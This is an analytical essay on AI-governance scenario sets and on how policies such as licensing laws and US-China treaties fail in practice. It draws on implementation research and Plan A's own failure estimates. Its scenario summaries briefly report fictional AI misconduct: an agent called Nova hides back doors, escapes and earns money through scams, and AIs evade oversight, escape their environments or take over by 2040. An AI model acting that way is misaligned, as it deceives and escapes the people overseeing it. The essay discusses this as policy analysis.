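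Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, for example, but reviewers suggested that the powers might settle into a long, tense standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The five final scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, and each has two endings. To help readers navigate the set, the team placed the scenarios on two familiar axes, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. It decided against attaching probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously rather than look for the most likely one.

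### Whether the factors cover implementation

Most of the nine factors describe technology or the balance of power. Of the three that concern safety measures, only guardrails is defined in terms of results. Scalable alignment counts as "yes" once somebody knows a method, whether or not companies use it. The safety agreement counts as "yes" once countries establish a binding framework.

The grid puts a treaty that every signatory obeys in the same cell as one that every signatory secretly breaks. The agreement exists in 120 of the 210 remaining combinations, and a policymaker can't tell from any of those 120 whether inspectors gained access.

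The team could have added a third value for an agreement that exists only on paper. That would give 768 combinations. If a paper agreement counted as no agreement, the same four exclusions would leave 300. The extra work seems manageable, since the team was going to group the remainder by judgement anyway. But a third value would solve only part of the problem, because delay, decay and withdrawal happen over time, while a cell describes the world at one moment. A treaty that works for three years and then falls apart would have to move from one cell to another.

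One of the discarded factors dealt directly with implementation: whether a leading AI company would cross a danger threshold in its own safety policy without having the promised protections ready. In theory the company would then have to pause, but the team was very unsure that it would. The team classified this factor as upstream because it expected the factor to mostly affect which companies led and whether a treaty followed. It discarded security against theft at AI companies for much the same reason. Both decisions make sense if the aim is a short list of independent factors. But implementation nearly always matters through its effect on something else, so filtering out upstream factors will tend to remove it.

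The team also estimated the size of the largest training run and how much AI research was automated in each scenario. It produced no comparable figures for compliance or inspection. *AI 2027* likewise estimates the number of chips far more carefully than it models legislatures.

### What the stories add to the grid

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* does include plans that go wrong. In its Diplomacy scenario, an American government agency approves the release of Nova, an AI agent that has already hidden back doors in its developer's systems. Escaped copies make about $140,000, mostly from scams, before the company and the US military's cyber command shut them down. A little over a year later, a leading AI company says it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release, and asks the American and Chinese governments for a ban. The two countries' presidents agree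 on something weaker. Companies may keep developing more capable models internally but may not release them to the public, and neither country will allow new open models above 10²⁷ operations.

In the "Unstable pause" ending, this deal gradually fails. This ending would still count on the grid as a future with no safety agreement, because only two countries have signed the deal and neither has restricted development.

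The first failure is a design fault by the rough test introduced earlier, because everyone keeps to the deal but outside safety researchers still can't get access to unreleased models and have to test their ideas on older ones. Implementation comes up when diplomats discuss chips with built-in monitoring and worry that someone might remove the monitoring hardware, make unmonitored chips in secret or bribe an inspector. No character in the story does any of these things. The deal erodes because its signatories lose interest in restraint. In 2031, the head of the leading AI company persuades a new president to allow a twelve-month pilot with powerful research agents. China follows within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a sprint.

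"Multipolar world", the standoff that reviewers suggested, is better on this subject. The US and China agree to a truce on military AI after a nuclear crisis, with no clear plan for enforcing it. The EU and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories. Then companies start selling formerly restricted models, and the auditors can't tell ordinary customer use from secret further training. Governments respond with sweeping limits on commercial AI, and markets crash again. The EU argues that it can't monitor systems it doesn't understand and so needs advanced AI of its own, which raises the question of who will inspect the EU. Each problem follows from the last attempt to make the truce work, as it usually does in a good account of what happens next.

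"Licensed utopia" is the scenario closest to this report's licensing law, and in it the plan goes much more smoothly. Dozens of countries sign a treaty under which licensed companies may develop advanced models, but only up to a capability limit that the countries review every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, takes on enforcement because there is little time to create a new body. In the story, the agency can draw on its experience of verification, but we aren't told where it finds people who can audit an AI company. Blackmailers get two researchers to reveal technical secrets, but the treaty countries promptly tighten security.

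The most ambitious of these three agreements therefore has the least trouble with enforcement, which is a weakness in how the set handles failure. Readers could conclude that treaties break down in the bad futures, but it would be more useful for them to know what could break the treaty in the good future.

### Using the set to choose policies

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* uses the scenarios to choose policies for Europe. Seven staff members rated more than forty options, and the group kept twenty that performed well across the five scenarios. The raters scored each option for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty of implementation, and separately considered how it would do in each future. The group also considered that governments might lack the capacity to carry out the policies. It recommended hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, arguing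 that all the other recommendations need in-house expertise.

Yet each option gets a single difficulty score for all five futures. Hiring those experts would presumably be much harder in Take-off, with companies bidding for the same people, than in a Plateau where AI start-ups have just collapsed. The scenarios contain the information needed to make that distinction, but the scoring doesn't use it. *AI Preparedness* also warns that partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results", because the options depend on one another. It concedes in its annex that the method doesn't capture those dependencies, so the exercise can't show what happens to the other options if one fails.

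Looking for robust policies can also undervalue measures that matter in only one future. An emergency power to shut down data centres might be vital in Take-off but pointless in the other four futures, so it would score badly on robustness however terrible Take-off was. Without probabilities, the group has no principled way to decide when a measure for one dangerous future is worth including. Robust decision making is a more systematic version of the same search that uses computer models to try policies in many simulated futures.

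### Government scenario sets

The British government has built its own set in a similar way. In 2023, officials chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded all but 13 as incoherent, and experts voted for the final five. For the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials rewrote the stories and used six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They do not estimate how likely each scenario is.

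The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see how it would fare. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which presented the earlier set, excludes government interventions for the same reason. This is a sensible design for testing policies, but it means that no published scenario can show a British policy failing, so officials have to write that part themselves. The guidance suggests that they ask what each world would mean for their area, which may not lead them to ask whether their own agency could cope.

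The British scale for global cooperation has much the same gap as the treaty factor. A score of 5 means nations agree on shared standards for governing AI. The "Augmented Growth" scenario gets a 5, although compliance with the international standards is only partial and people increasingly suspect some countries of subverting them. An official would have to read the full story to learn this, because the score doesn't reflect it.

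The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a simpler set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and Docherty also advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios. The think tank's researchers belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, a study group founded by Convergence Analysis in which people from several organisations criticise one another's drafts. This criticism probably improves the drafts, but because the groups overlap, scenario sets that look independent may share blind spots.

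Sets of scenarios also go out of date, and a policy that does well in all five futures may still fail in one outside the set. In the Plateau scenario, published in July 2025, general-purpose agents are still struggling in 2026 and progress levels off by the end of that year. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was reporting that AI systems already worked with high autonomy. It cited measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could finish about half the time. These had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Even in the slowest British scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

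### The case for depth

Writers of single detailed stories can reasonably reply that a set spreads their effort too thinly for contradictions to show. The AI Futures Project discovered the missing verification technology by writing out its pause in detail. A team with ten endings to write can't go into that much detail. "Licensed utopia" covers a year of international debate and the signing of the treaty in one sentence.

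The "Unstable pause" scenario supports the objection that scenarios neglect implementation failure. The presidents' deal stops companies from releasing advanced models to the public but doesn't restrict internal development. Two years later in the story, the deal is the obstacle to running research agents inside a closed government facility, though its terms don't seem to forbid this. Anyone who had drafted the agreement's clauses would probably have noticed the inconsistency.

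Detail doesn't guarantee a convincing scenario either. *AI 2027* describes its central year in far more detail than any of these endings contains, but its hopeful branch still depends on rival chief executives quietly accepting the loss of their computing power. "Multipolar world" has a better chain of consequences in about a page.

The two methods also reveal different faults. A month-by-month version of "Silicon blackmail" would show more about how the American order works, such as how officials find out what a cloud customer is training. But someone would have to write "Decentralised mayhem" to see that a similar ban, passed a year earlier, might have prevented the disaster in that future. A planner with limited time could use a set of rough scenarios to find the futures in which a policy's value changes most, then write one or two of those in detail.

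The two camps already cooperate. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts, and the Centre's team used *AI 2027*'s forecast of available compute as an upper limit for its own estimates.

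## The objection that scenarios leave out how plans fail in practice

Single storylines and scenario sets have both included policies that go wrong, but both have tended to let the policies behind their good endings succeed too easily. Some critics think people spend too much time on forecasts and scenarios when they could be preparing plans and talking to officials. Others object that a government in a scenario often adopts a policy and then runs it competently simply because the author says so. A third objection is that a country in a scenario usually acts like one person, with no ministries, provincial officials or companies that want different things. A critic can hold any of these views without the others, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

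### Time spent on forecasts

After *AI 2027* came out, a participant in an online discussion complained that detailed scenarios had become fashionable among people worried about AI, even though the field was close to the limits of what anyone could know. A commenter who broadly agreed wanted less forecasting and more planning for a sudden change in political will. Nobody can predict many of the details in a long scenario, the commenter argued, and many of them wouldn't change what the people with real influence over the AI race ought to do. The commenter thought the AI Futures Project should have spent less time on long documents and more on meeting policymakers, building a presence in Washington and writing policy recommendations. But the commenter admired the team, had passed the criticism on to it, and assumed it had thoughtful reasons for its choices.

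Planning for a change in political will means doing specific work before it happens. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and legislators who have ignored a licensing bill for two years suddenly want to vote on it within a month. If someone has already drafted the clauses, worked out the agency's budget and found forty engineers willing to join, the legislators can pass a workable law. Otherwise they will probably pass whatever draft is available, which a company may have written.

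Others in the discussion defended *AI 2027* mainly as a way to communicate. In their experience, people outside the field want a concrete story from beginning to end, and a writer can give them one by picking a single future from the many that seem plausible. One participant saw the wave of scenarios as an overcorrection to years of complaints from outsiders that the field never went into detail. If the defenders are right about what people want, a scenario may help to get the meetings the commenter was asking for.

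The comment doesn't establish that forecasting displaced any practical work. A field could grow from 100 people, with 5 writing scenarios and 20 working on implementation, to 300 people, with 45 writing scenarios and 50 working on implementation. Two and a half times as many people would then be working on implementation, although their share of the field would have fallen from 20% to about 17%, which looks like crowding out.

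To show that scenarios crowd out implementation work, a critic would have to find work that would have gone ahead if nobody had been writing scenarios. Funders' records would be fairly direct evidence if they showed that a funder turned down strong proposals on staffing or enforcement and spent the same money on scenarios. Staff calendars might also help, if they showed that policy analysts met fewer officials while drafting a scenario and didn't make up the meetings afterwards. If scenario writers go on to more forecasting or leave the field when a project ends, the project probably wasn't keeping them from practical work. Officials who agreed to a meeting because they had read the scenario would also be evidence against crowding out.

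The commenter offered no figures of this kind, but advice to one small team doesn't require them. A team that spends a week on a scenario's footnotes can't spend that week in congressional offices. Even then, the time won't necessarily be as useful there, because a person who writes good scenarios may be poor at persuading a senator's staff.

### What happened in Oakland

The complaint about content has a long history in political science, and much of it goes back to one building project. In the late 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to reduce unemployment among minorities in Oakland, California. It planned to fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal, then lease the terminal to a private company that would expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed to support the plan, and there was little open conflict. Yet almost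 nothing had happened after several years, as O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*.

The standard account is Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973). In a passage that O'Toole quotes, they describe the causes of failure as "of a prosaic and everyday character", and they found no villain or major political battle. People had to keep to agreements they had already made, and many offices had to give their approval. For example, few of the unemployed had the skills the projects required, so the plan needed training programmes, which brought in the Department of Labor. The agency set up a task force of young staff to speed up the work, but the rest of its Washington staff apparently didn't share the urgency.

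Pressman and Wildavsky called this problem the complexity of joint action and illustrated it with simple arithmetic. They counted 70 separate agreements, or clearances, at 30 decision points. If each clearance has the same probability *p* of being granted, independent of the others, the chance that all 70 are granted is *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance that all 70 come through | Clearances needed to push the chance of success below 50% |
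|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,600 | 7 |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |

A scenario writer can hide many of these clearances in one sentence. "Congress passes the licensing law and the agency opens in spring" might cover a budget request, a lease, security vetting for staff, an agreement with the energy regulator about electricity data, and a contract for testing software. By this arithmetic, leaving these steps out is a mistake even though each one looks close to certain.

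### What is wrong with the arithmetic

Many government programmes work, although the arithmetic implies that they would hardly ever succeed. The book's subtitle calls it amazing that federal programmes work at all, but it is at least as likely that something is wrong with the model.

One problem is that the model assumes clearances are independent, when in practice they influence each other. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, notes that an earlier critic, Bowen, had already relaxed this assumption, and finds that the paradox depends on the model's assumptions and computations. Once the finance ministry and the largest AI company have accepted a licensing law, for example, smaller companies have less reason to hold out. Suppose the first 10 clearances have a 95% chance each, and their success raises the chance of each of the remaining 60 to 99.9%. The chance of getting all 70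 is then about 56%, compared with under 3% if every clearance stays at 95%. An official can create this effect deliberately by starting with the people whose agreement will persuade others.

Refusals aren't always final either. If an agency can ask twice, and each request has an independent 95% chance of success, only 1 clearance in 400 fails for good, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to about 84%. Officials can also bundle several approvals into one negotiation, or drop a part of the policy that someone refuses to accept. But a company whose business depends on avoiding the rule will probably refuse again, so its second answer isn't independent of its first. And an agency that keeps dropping contested parts may lose most of the original policy, even if it gets every clearance.

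Alexander also found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. So the table is useful for showing how small risks add up, but it is not a sound basis for estimating the chance that a particular AI policy will succeed.

A version of the argument based on delay survives most of this criticism. Even if everyone says yes, seventy clearances obtained one after another, at two weeks each, take 140 weeks. That is about two years and eight months, longer than *AI 2027* takes to reach superintelligence. Asking twice improves the odds of agreement but adds to the delay. Agencies can pursue many clearances at once, and a frightened government may move much faster than the one in Oakland did. But a scenario writer who wants a licensing agency working by a certain month should at least check when someone would have had to start.

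The wider claim that most plans fail when they are carried out is harder to support from this literature. Sabatier (1986) writes in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation* that most early American studies examined a single case and reached very pessimistic conclusions. Later researchers compared cases and tried to explain why implementation varied. Researchers who pick a famous disappointment can learn a lot about how it happened, but not how common disappointments are. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky's claim to have started a new field was dubious because they had effectively ignored the relevant studies in public administration.

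Linder and Peters (1987), in *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation*, complained that people had used "implementation" so often, and to explain so many successes and failures, that the word had lost any clarity. The same could easily happen in AI governance. If regulators call a badly chosen compute threshold an implementation failure, for example, they may hire more inspectors to enforce it when the threshold itself is wrong.

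### Whether scenarios assume competence

Some scenarios do show plans failing, so the objection is false as a claim about all of them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain evades its promise to the British safety institute, and in "Unstable pause" the presidents' deal erodes. The objection is much stronger against hopeful endings, such as the slowdown in *AI 2027* or "Licensed utopia".

There is a good reason for some of this smoothness. In its critique of *AI 2027*, MIRI calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth", but notes that adding a couple of strange, important events wouldn't straightforwardly fix it. The story would be more realistic in its general weirdness, but those particular events would be unlikely to happen. This is also why the single most likely story can end in 2027 when the median estimate is several years later. Most surprises that could greatly change the timing would slow things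 down, but no particular surprise is likely enough to include in the story.

The licensing law discussed earlier is an example. It could fail in six ways, from missing staff to a neighbour's withdrawal. If each has an independent 15% chance of happening, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 38%, while the chance that a lawsuit delays the rules and everything else goes well is about 7%. An author who wants the most likely single story should therefore write the one without failures. But the chance of at least one failure is 62%, so a reader who treats the story without failures as typical will be badly misled.

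An author can address this objection by writing one version in which the plan goes smoothly and a second with the single failure that would do the most damage. This takes more work, but much less than writing an entirely new scenario. Writers who prescribe a plan have the strongest reason to do it, since they are asking readers to adopt that plan. A writer who is only forecasting can reasonably leave out unlikely mishaps, as long as readers know they have been left out.

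### Countries as single actors

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes some internal politics in the United States, most visibly the Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4, but much less in China. China's leadership nationalises AI research in mid-2026, and the country's best researchers eventually join a collective led by DeepCent, with little sign of resistance from the companies or local governments that would lose by it.

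People who study China's institutions tend to describe something messier. In the U.S.-China Perception Monitor interview *What is Global China?*, Jessica DiCarlo lists ministries, state-owned enterprises, provincial actors and financiers, and says the result is "really improvised, fragmented projects". She is discussing China's activity abroad, so this is only indirect evidence about how Beijing would regulate AI at home. She also warns against treating such practices as uniquely Chinese.

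This can change which policy looks sensible. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that both sides of the American debate on export controls have overlooked the incentives inside China's AI system. Sun thinks that dependence on scarce resources partly drives Chinese organisations to acquire AI capability, and that tighter controls deepen this dependence and so strengthen the system they were meant to weaken. An analyst who treats China as one actor that either has chips or lacks them would have trouble seeing this effect, even if Sun is wrong about its size.

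Looking inside a government may also reveal allies. Dialogue Earth's *Understanding China's domestic agenda can end UN climate gridlock* gives the example of a US-China deal on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases. Some Chinese agencies wanted to regulate HFCs, but state-owned enterprises didn't. Both presidents needed a result from their summit at Sunnylands, which gave China's main planning commission more room to side with the agencies. A scenario that says only "China agrees" would leave out how the Americans helped bring about that agreement.

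Even if scenarios need more detail, one that covered every province would be unreadable. A reasonable rule is to include an internal actor when its choice could plausibly change the outcome. That actor may be a head of government, as the reader who wrote to the AI Futures Project about presidential whims argued, or a city official who doesn't want to lose a data centre.

### Testing a treaty plan against Chinese politics

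In 2025, one researcher applied this kind of criticism to a real proposal, *A Narrow Path*, which had been published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The plan's first phase is a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, to give humanity time to learn how to build them safely. Governments would ban AIs that can escape their environments and AIs that improve other AIs. They would also require developers to keep models bounded and predictable, and to get a licence for any model above a certain size. National regulators, oversight inside companies and an international treaty would enforce these rules. Later phases deal with international coordination and building safe, transformative AI.

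The researcher examined the plan's opening phase at a short event hosted by Apart Research and ControlAI, the plan's sponsor. The researcher had found plenty of work on China's AI rules and on the incentives of states, but no China-focused work on AI governance that explained what might go wrong after China signed a treaty. During the event, the researcher identified four assumptions in the plan that looked doubtful in China.

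#### Independent regulators

*A Narrow Path* says national regulators should be adequately independent of political decisions. They would need that independence because they could stop a training run, permanently revoke a licence, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

The researcher argued that a regulator in China faces pressure from central government, local government and government-backed companies. The precedents include attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s, and the cancelled stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group in 2020. An early version of the analysis said that the securities regulator had blocked the listing at the last minute, after founder Jack Ma's public criticism of financial regulation alarmed central authorities. The researcher also cited a 2025 report on AI safety in China,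 which described current AI enforcement as coming in campaigns, with selective and uneven results.

The Ant case supports only part of the argument. It suggests that a Chinese regulator follows the political leadership, which in that case wanted a company stopped. If the leadership wanted the treaty to work, the regulator's lack of independence could make enforcement harsher. But such a regulator wouldn't keep enforcing the rules after the leadership changed its mind.

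The proposed remedy was to ask for competence, transparency and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear sector already works somewhat like this. Its regulators sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also carries out inspections under a treaty.

#### Local enforcement

Even a sincere national government relies on local officials for much of the daily work. In China, those officials gain from growth, investment and prestige, all of which an AI company can bring to their region. The researcher cited iFlytek, a company in Anhui province, and the cloud computing centres of Guizhou as examples of local champions that officials might want to protect.

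The best of the four precedents is China's 2013 plan to cut air pollution. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. The case shows in detail how the plan failed in practice and also how the failure was fixed, which is more than most scenarios do.

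Negotiators can't very well write into a treaty that they distrust one signatory's local officials. The researcher suggested providing equipment, training and common procedures as technical support, which would also let an international body see what was happening. Another option was to involve the central government and the Party more directly. Studies have linked greater involvement by Party members to more transparent regulation of food safety, for instance. But the researcher was unsure about this, because it would move further from independent regulation and make the system depend more on the national leadership's continued support.

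#### Companies that monitor themselves

*A Narrow Path* draws on Western examples, such as drug companies and nuclear operators that run internal review boards and compliance training because the law holds them liable for harm. The researcher thought Chinese technology companies had weaker internal checks, less liability and stronger competitive pressure. The researcher cited Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android to collect excessive user data and interfere with rivals' apps. Its internal oversight bodies lacked the independence and technical skill to challenge the people running the business.

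For an AI company, the equivalent would be concealing how much compute a project used while internal reviewers approved paperwork that looked correct. The researcher accepted that this could happen anywhere, and the Volkswagen case supports that view. The analysis also described a flaw in the licensing threshold that would exist even if every company told the truth. Some Chinese models were already approaching the abilities of much larger Western ones with far less training compute, and developers could improve a model further by giving it more compute when people use it.

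Better training records and monitoring built into chips would make concealment harder. They would also require cooperation from data centre operators, chipmakers and the officials who supervise them, so the technical remedy faces the same political problem. The researcher suggested that the Party committees already inside technology companies might provide some supervision, if their members cared about AI safety.

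#### A lasting commitment

The researcher expected the largest problem to come from national governments. China still had trouble making the most advanced chips at scale, so it had reason to stay in a treaty that preserved its access to foreign markets. If China could make its own chips, it would lose less by leaving. The United States, as the leader, might already see little reason to sign an agreement that let others catch up.

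None of the precedents for this assumption is Chinese. The early version of the analysis mentioned the withdrawals of North Korea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia from a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This range of countries makes the point more general, and probably more convincing, but also makes it an objection to ambitious AI treaties everywhere.

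*A Narrow Path* deals with governments that break away only in its second phase, once the treaty system is running. The researcher wanted incentives from the start. Sanctions and trade restrictions could make leaving expensive, while members could get advanced chips with safety controls, senior roles in joint projects and a promised share of the economic benefits if any country develops safe AGI.

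The researcher did not conclude that a treaty with China was hopeless. Modest revisions could deal with some of the problems, and central control could help if the leadership wanted the treaty to succeed. The American government and the leading AI companies might be the greater obstacle at present. If Western negotiators assumed from the start that China would cheat, they could make cheating more likely.

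### Criticism by scenario

For each assumption, the researcher wrote a short story of how the plan might fail. In one, China signs the treaty and its regulators follow it at first, but then they overlook some under-reporting and a suspiciously weak test result. The concessions add up until a leading lab is on its way to superintelligence, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping. In another, a lab becomes the pride of its region, and local officials manage the inspections on its behalf. In the last, one of the two powers supports a lab that skirts the treaty, the other responds in kind, and the agreement collapses.

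These are scenarios, though very short ones, so the exercise is evidence against the idea that the scenario method can't deal with implementation failure. It suggests that people find such failures with the method when they look for them and know something about the institutions involved. The exercise also took little time compared with *AI 2027*, so a lack of time seems a poor reason to skip it.

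The stories also have the usual weaknesses of scenarios. Each follows one path, and the researcher gave no probabilities. They also stop early. In the pollution case, Beijing eventually noticed and sent inspectors, so the story of the protected regional lab should continue until Beijing does the same. The treaty's value would depend heavily on whether those inspectors arrive before the lab has built something dangerous.

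### Whether it is too early to ask

Scenario writers can answer some of this well by pointing out that nobody can examine how a plan would be carried out until there is a plan. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), Van Meter and Van Horn say that implementation starts only after a decision has set the goals, the legislature has passed the law and someone has committed the funds. They quote Pressman and Wildavsky: "You can't finish what you haven't started." The test of *A Narrow Path* is a small example. The researcher could ask who would pressure the regulators because ControlAI had specified regulators and listed their powers. A call for "responsible AI development" would have given the researcher nothing to test.

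But this reply concerns when implementation begins, and planners can think about implementation well before then. Williams (1980), in *The Implementation Perspective*, argues that decision makers should ask how hard each option would be to carry out before they choose one, and finds it strange that people almost never ask such an obvious question. Some researchers have tried to make the question easier to answer. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* presents a first, simple computer model of the Oakland case, meant eventually to help policy designers examine feasibility before a programme starts.

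A harder reply to answer is that early detail may be wasted. Pressman and Wildavsky studied a real project. Their book was part of a larger research effort at Berkeley, the Oakland Project. *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy* describes how the project's scholars tried to capture the politics of implementation as it unfolded. No international AI licensing agency exists to study. A planner could work for six months on a staffing chart and inspection forms for one, only for negotiators to drop the compute threshold and regulate something else.

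Williams distinguishes between two things an organisation has to do: carry out the decision it has just made, and build the capacity to carry out later decisions that nobody has specified yet. Inspection forms for one law can wait until the law is close to passing. Training people who can work out from a data centre's records what its owner has been doing takes much longer, and governments would need those people for a licensing law, a treaty with China, or an investigation after an accident.

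## AI 2040: Plan A and its authors' estimate of failure

Unlike most plans for advanced AI, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) includes an estimate of how likely it is to fail. It is a prescriptive scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, with supplements on secret cheating, inspection technology and how the deal might decline. This attention to failure makes it the hardest test of the objection that scenario writers neglect implementation, yet many of its critics have still attacked the politics and the enforcement.

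### What Plan A proposes

The story starts from the race that *AI 2027* described. In *AI 2040*, the post that announced the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. In the story, the two governments make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Kokotajlo explained the deal as four principles in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The first is to gain time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. The second is total research transparency, which means companies publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely so that other companies and countries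 catch up with the leaders, which Kokotajlo expects to follow from the first two. The fourth is to keep the progress reversible. Compute keeps growing during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, a new race would run much faster than the old one would have.

Reversibility requires each country to be able to disable the other's data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a broadly sympathetic critic, describes how this would work. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival power to keep running. If China catches the United States cheating, it destroys the American data centres and stops sending the messages, and the United States does the same if it catches China. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute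 destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

Each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator, and a Consortium of governments decides which newly published algorithms are too dangerous to use. Even under the slowdown, AI improves fairly quickly until the mid-2030s, when it outperforms the top human experts, and then pauses. Rodriguez and Cox mention economic growth of about 85% by 2032–33 and only 8% of people in America still having jobs by 2036–37.

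The scenario branches on the American government's choice, with four alternatives called Plans B, C, D and S. Plan S halts frontier progress indefinitely. Plan D is close to the race ending of *AI 2027*. Plans B and C fall in between, without the deal, and one reader summed up B as fighting China. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's answer to a critic who works at an AI company, the other plans allow at most a few months to try out alignment methods before people have to hand over to their AIs.

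In the comments on the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of the authors says he wrote these branches in less detail than the main story and let them trail off without a definite outcome. The project calls Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Readers who want to compare the two have a long, detailed story for Plan A but only a sketch for Plan S.

### What is recommended and what is predicted

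The authors recommend implementing Plan A but don't expect that to happen. The effects described in the story are their predictions of what would follow if it did. In the story, the plan works "successfully, albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". Scott Alexander says more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to.

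The rule makes sense for adoption, because anyone who recommends a policy has to describe a world in which a government adopts it, however unlikely that is. But "implementation" normally also covers carrying the policy out. Taken literally, the rule means that for eleven years the United States never lets the leading companies capture its regulator, never leaves its inspectors short of money, and never elects a president who wants to withdraw. The story can include Chinese evasion as a prediction, but the rule excludes most American failures. A doctor who describes what a course of antibiotics does may assume that the patient takes it, but should also mention it if half of patients stop early.

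Dave Friedman makes a similar complaint in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writing that authors who want to stress-test a policy can't take for granted the political change it needs. This is a little unfair, since Plan A's authors say openly that they are not predicting adoption. The criticism applies better to the years after the deal, when the same politicians, courts and companies have to keep it going.

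A reader who admired the scenario commented under the announcement that it left some political assumptions unstated. American leaders in 2028 would have to accept that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy can't be separated from competition with China, although most politicians see the two as unrelated. The reader also wondered why the government never takes over the AI companies. The public dislikes the companies, both presidential candidates in the story are trying out increasingly dramatic ideas, and the Defense Production Act may provide the legal authority.

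### How the supplements deal with failure

One supplement lists the assumptions the plan rests on. Larsen (2026) shows how the authors think about them in *Plan A*, a post on further research, published the day after the launch. In the story, the Consortium quickly becomes confident that nobody can steal the weights of its models, and lets companies resume scaling in January 2030. Larsen says this date doesn't matter much, because the countries could stay paused until they were confident. It does matter that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. Most of the scenarios described earlier don't make this useful distinction between details of the story and assumptions the plan depends on.

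Another supplement discusses whether a government could secretly build superintelligence with chips hidden from inspectors. The authors think it probably couldn't, because compute drives much of the progress and a hidden project would have so little. One of them gave rough figures in an online discussion. At the start of 2029, the story's world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and about half of it goes to AI research. The secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, roughly 1/200 of the research total.

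Larsen's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would run six times slower with a tenth of the compute (80% range 3.5 to 8). If every tenfold reduction had the same effect, a project with 200 times less compute would run about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. The authors also worked through a worst case, a secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, and concluded that it would probably fail. Larsen is less confident than this suggests. Members of the team had different intuitions while writing, and they remain substantially uncertain.

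The result also depends on how many good algorithms reach the secret project, which is one reason Plan A restrains algorithmic progress and lets compute grow. Total transparency would seem to give the secret project more algorithms, since its staff can read published research too. But *Our response to Séb Krier* says transparency has the advantage of giving companies less reason to invent algorithms, since they would have to give them away.

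Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware for verification would cost less than ten billion dollars. But according to Friedman, the project's own assessment is that many essential systems don't exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. The scenario still goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

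Some of this analysis shaped the plan. The data centres are in Mongolia and Canada because the authors thought the deal might collapse, and the preference for compute over algorithms comes partly from their analysis of secret projects. The supplement on the deal's decline had less effect on the main story, in which the deal is still in force in 2040.

### The odds

Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That leaves a roughly 52% chance that a deal, once made, lasts ten years in reasonable shape. Multiplying this by the 3 to 15% range gives a chance of about 2 to 8% that the deal both happens and lasts that long.

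This multiplication assumes that the 48% applies once a deal exists, and that both estimates concern the same kind of deal. It also assumes that authors who disagree about adoption agree about decline, which seems doubtful. Someone who expects governments to agree to a deal easily probably also expects them to keep to it, in which case the true range is wider than 2 to 8%. An impaired deal might still do some good. A deal that lasts ten years from 2029 ends in 2039, a year before the AIs take over.

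In a late July interview, Kokotajlo gave a higher range, 5 to 20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which is a broader outcome. The same multiplication would then give about 3 to 10%. Timewell (2026) followed Plan A's changelog and found corrections and updates to the supplements as late as 23 September, with nothing newer by 29 October.

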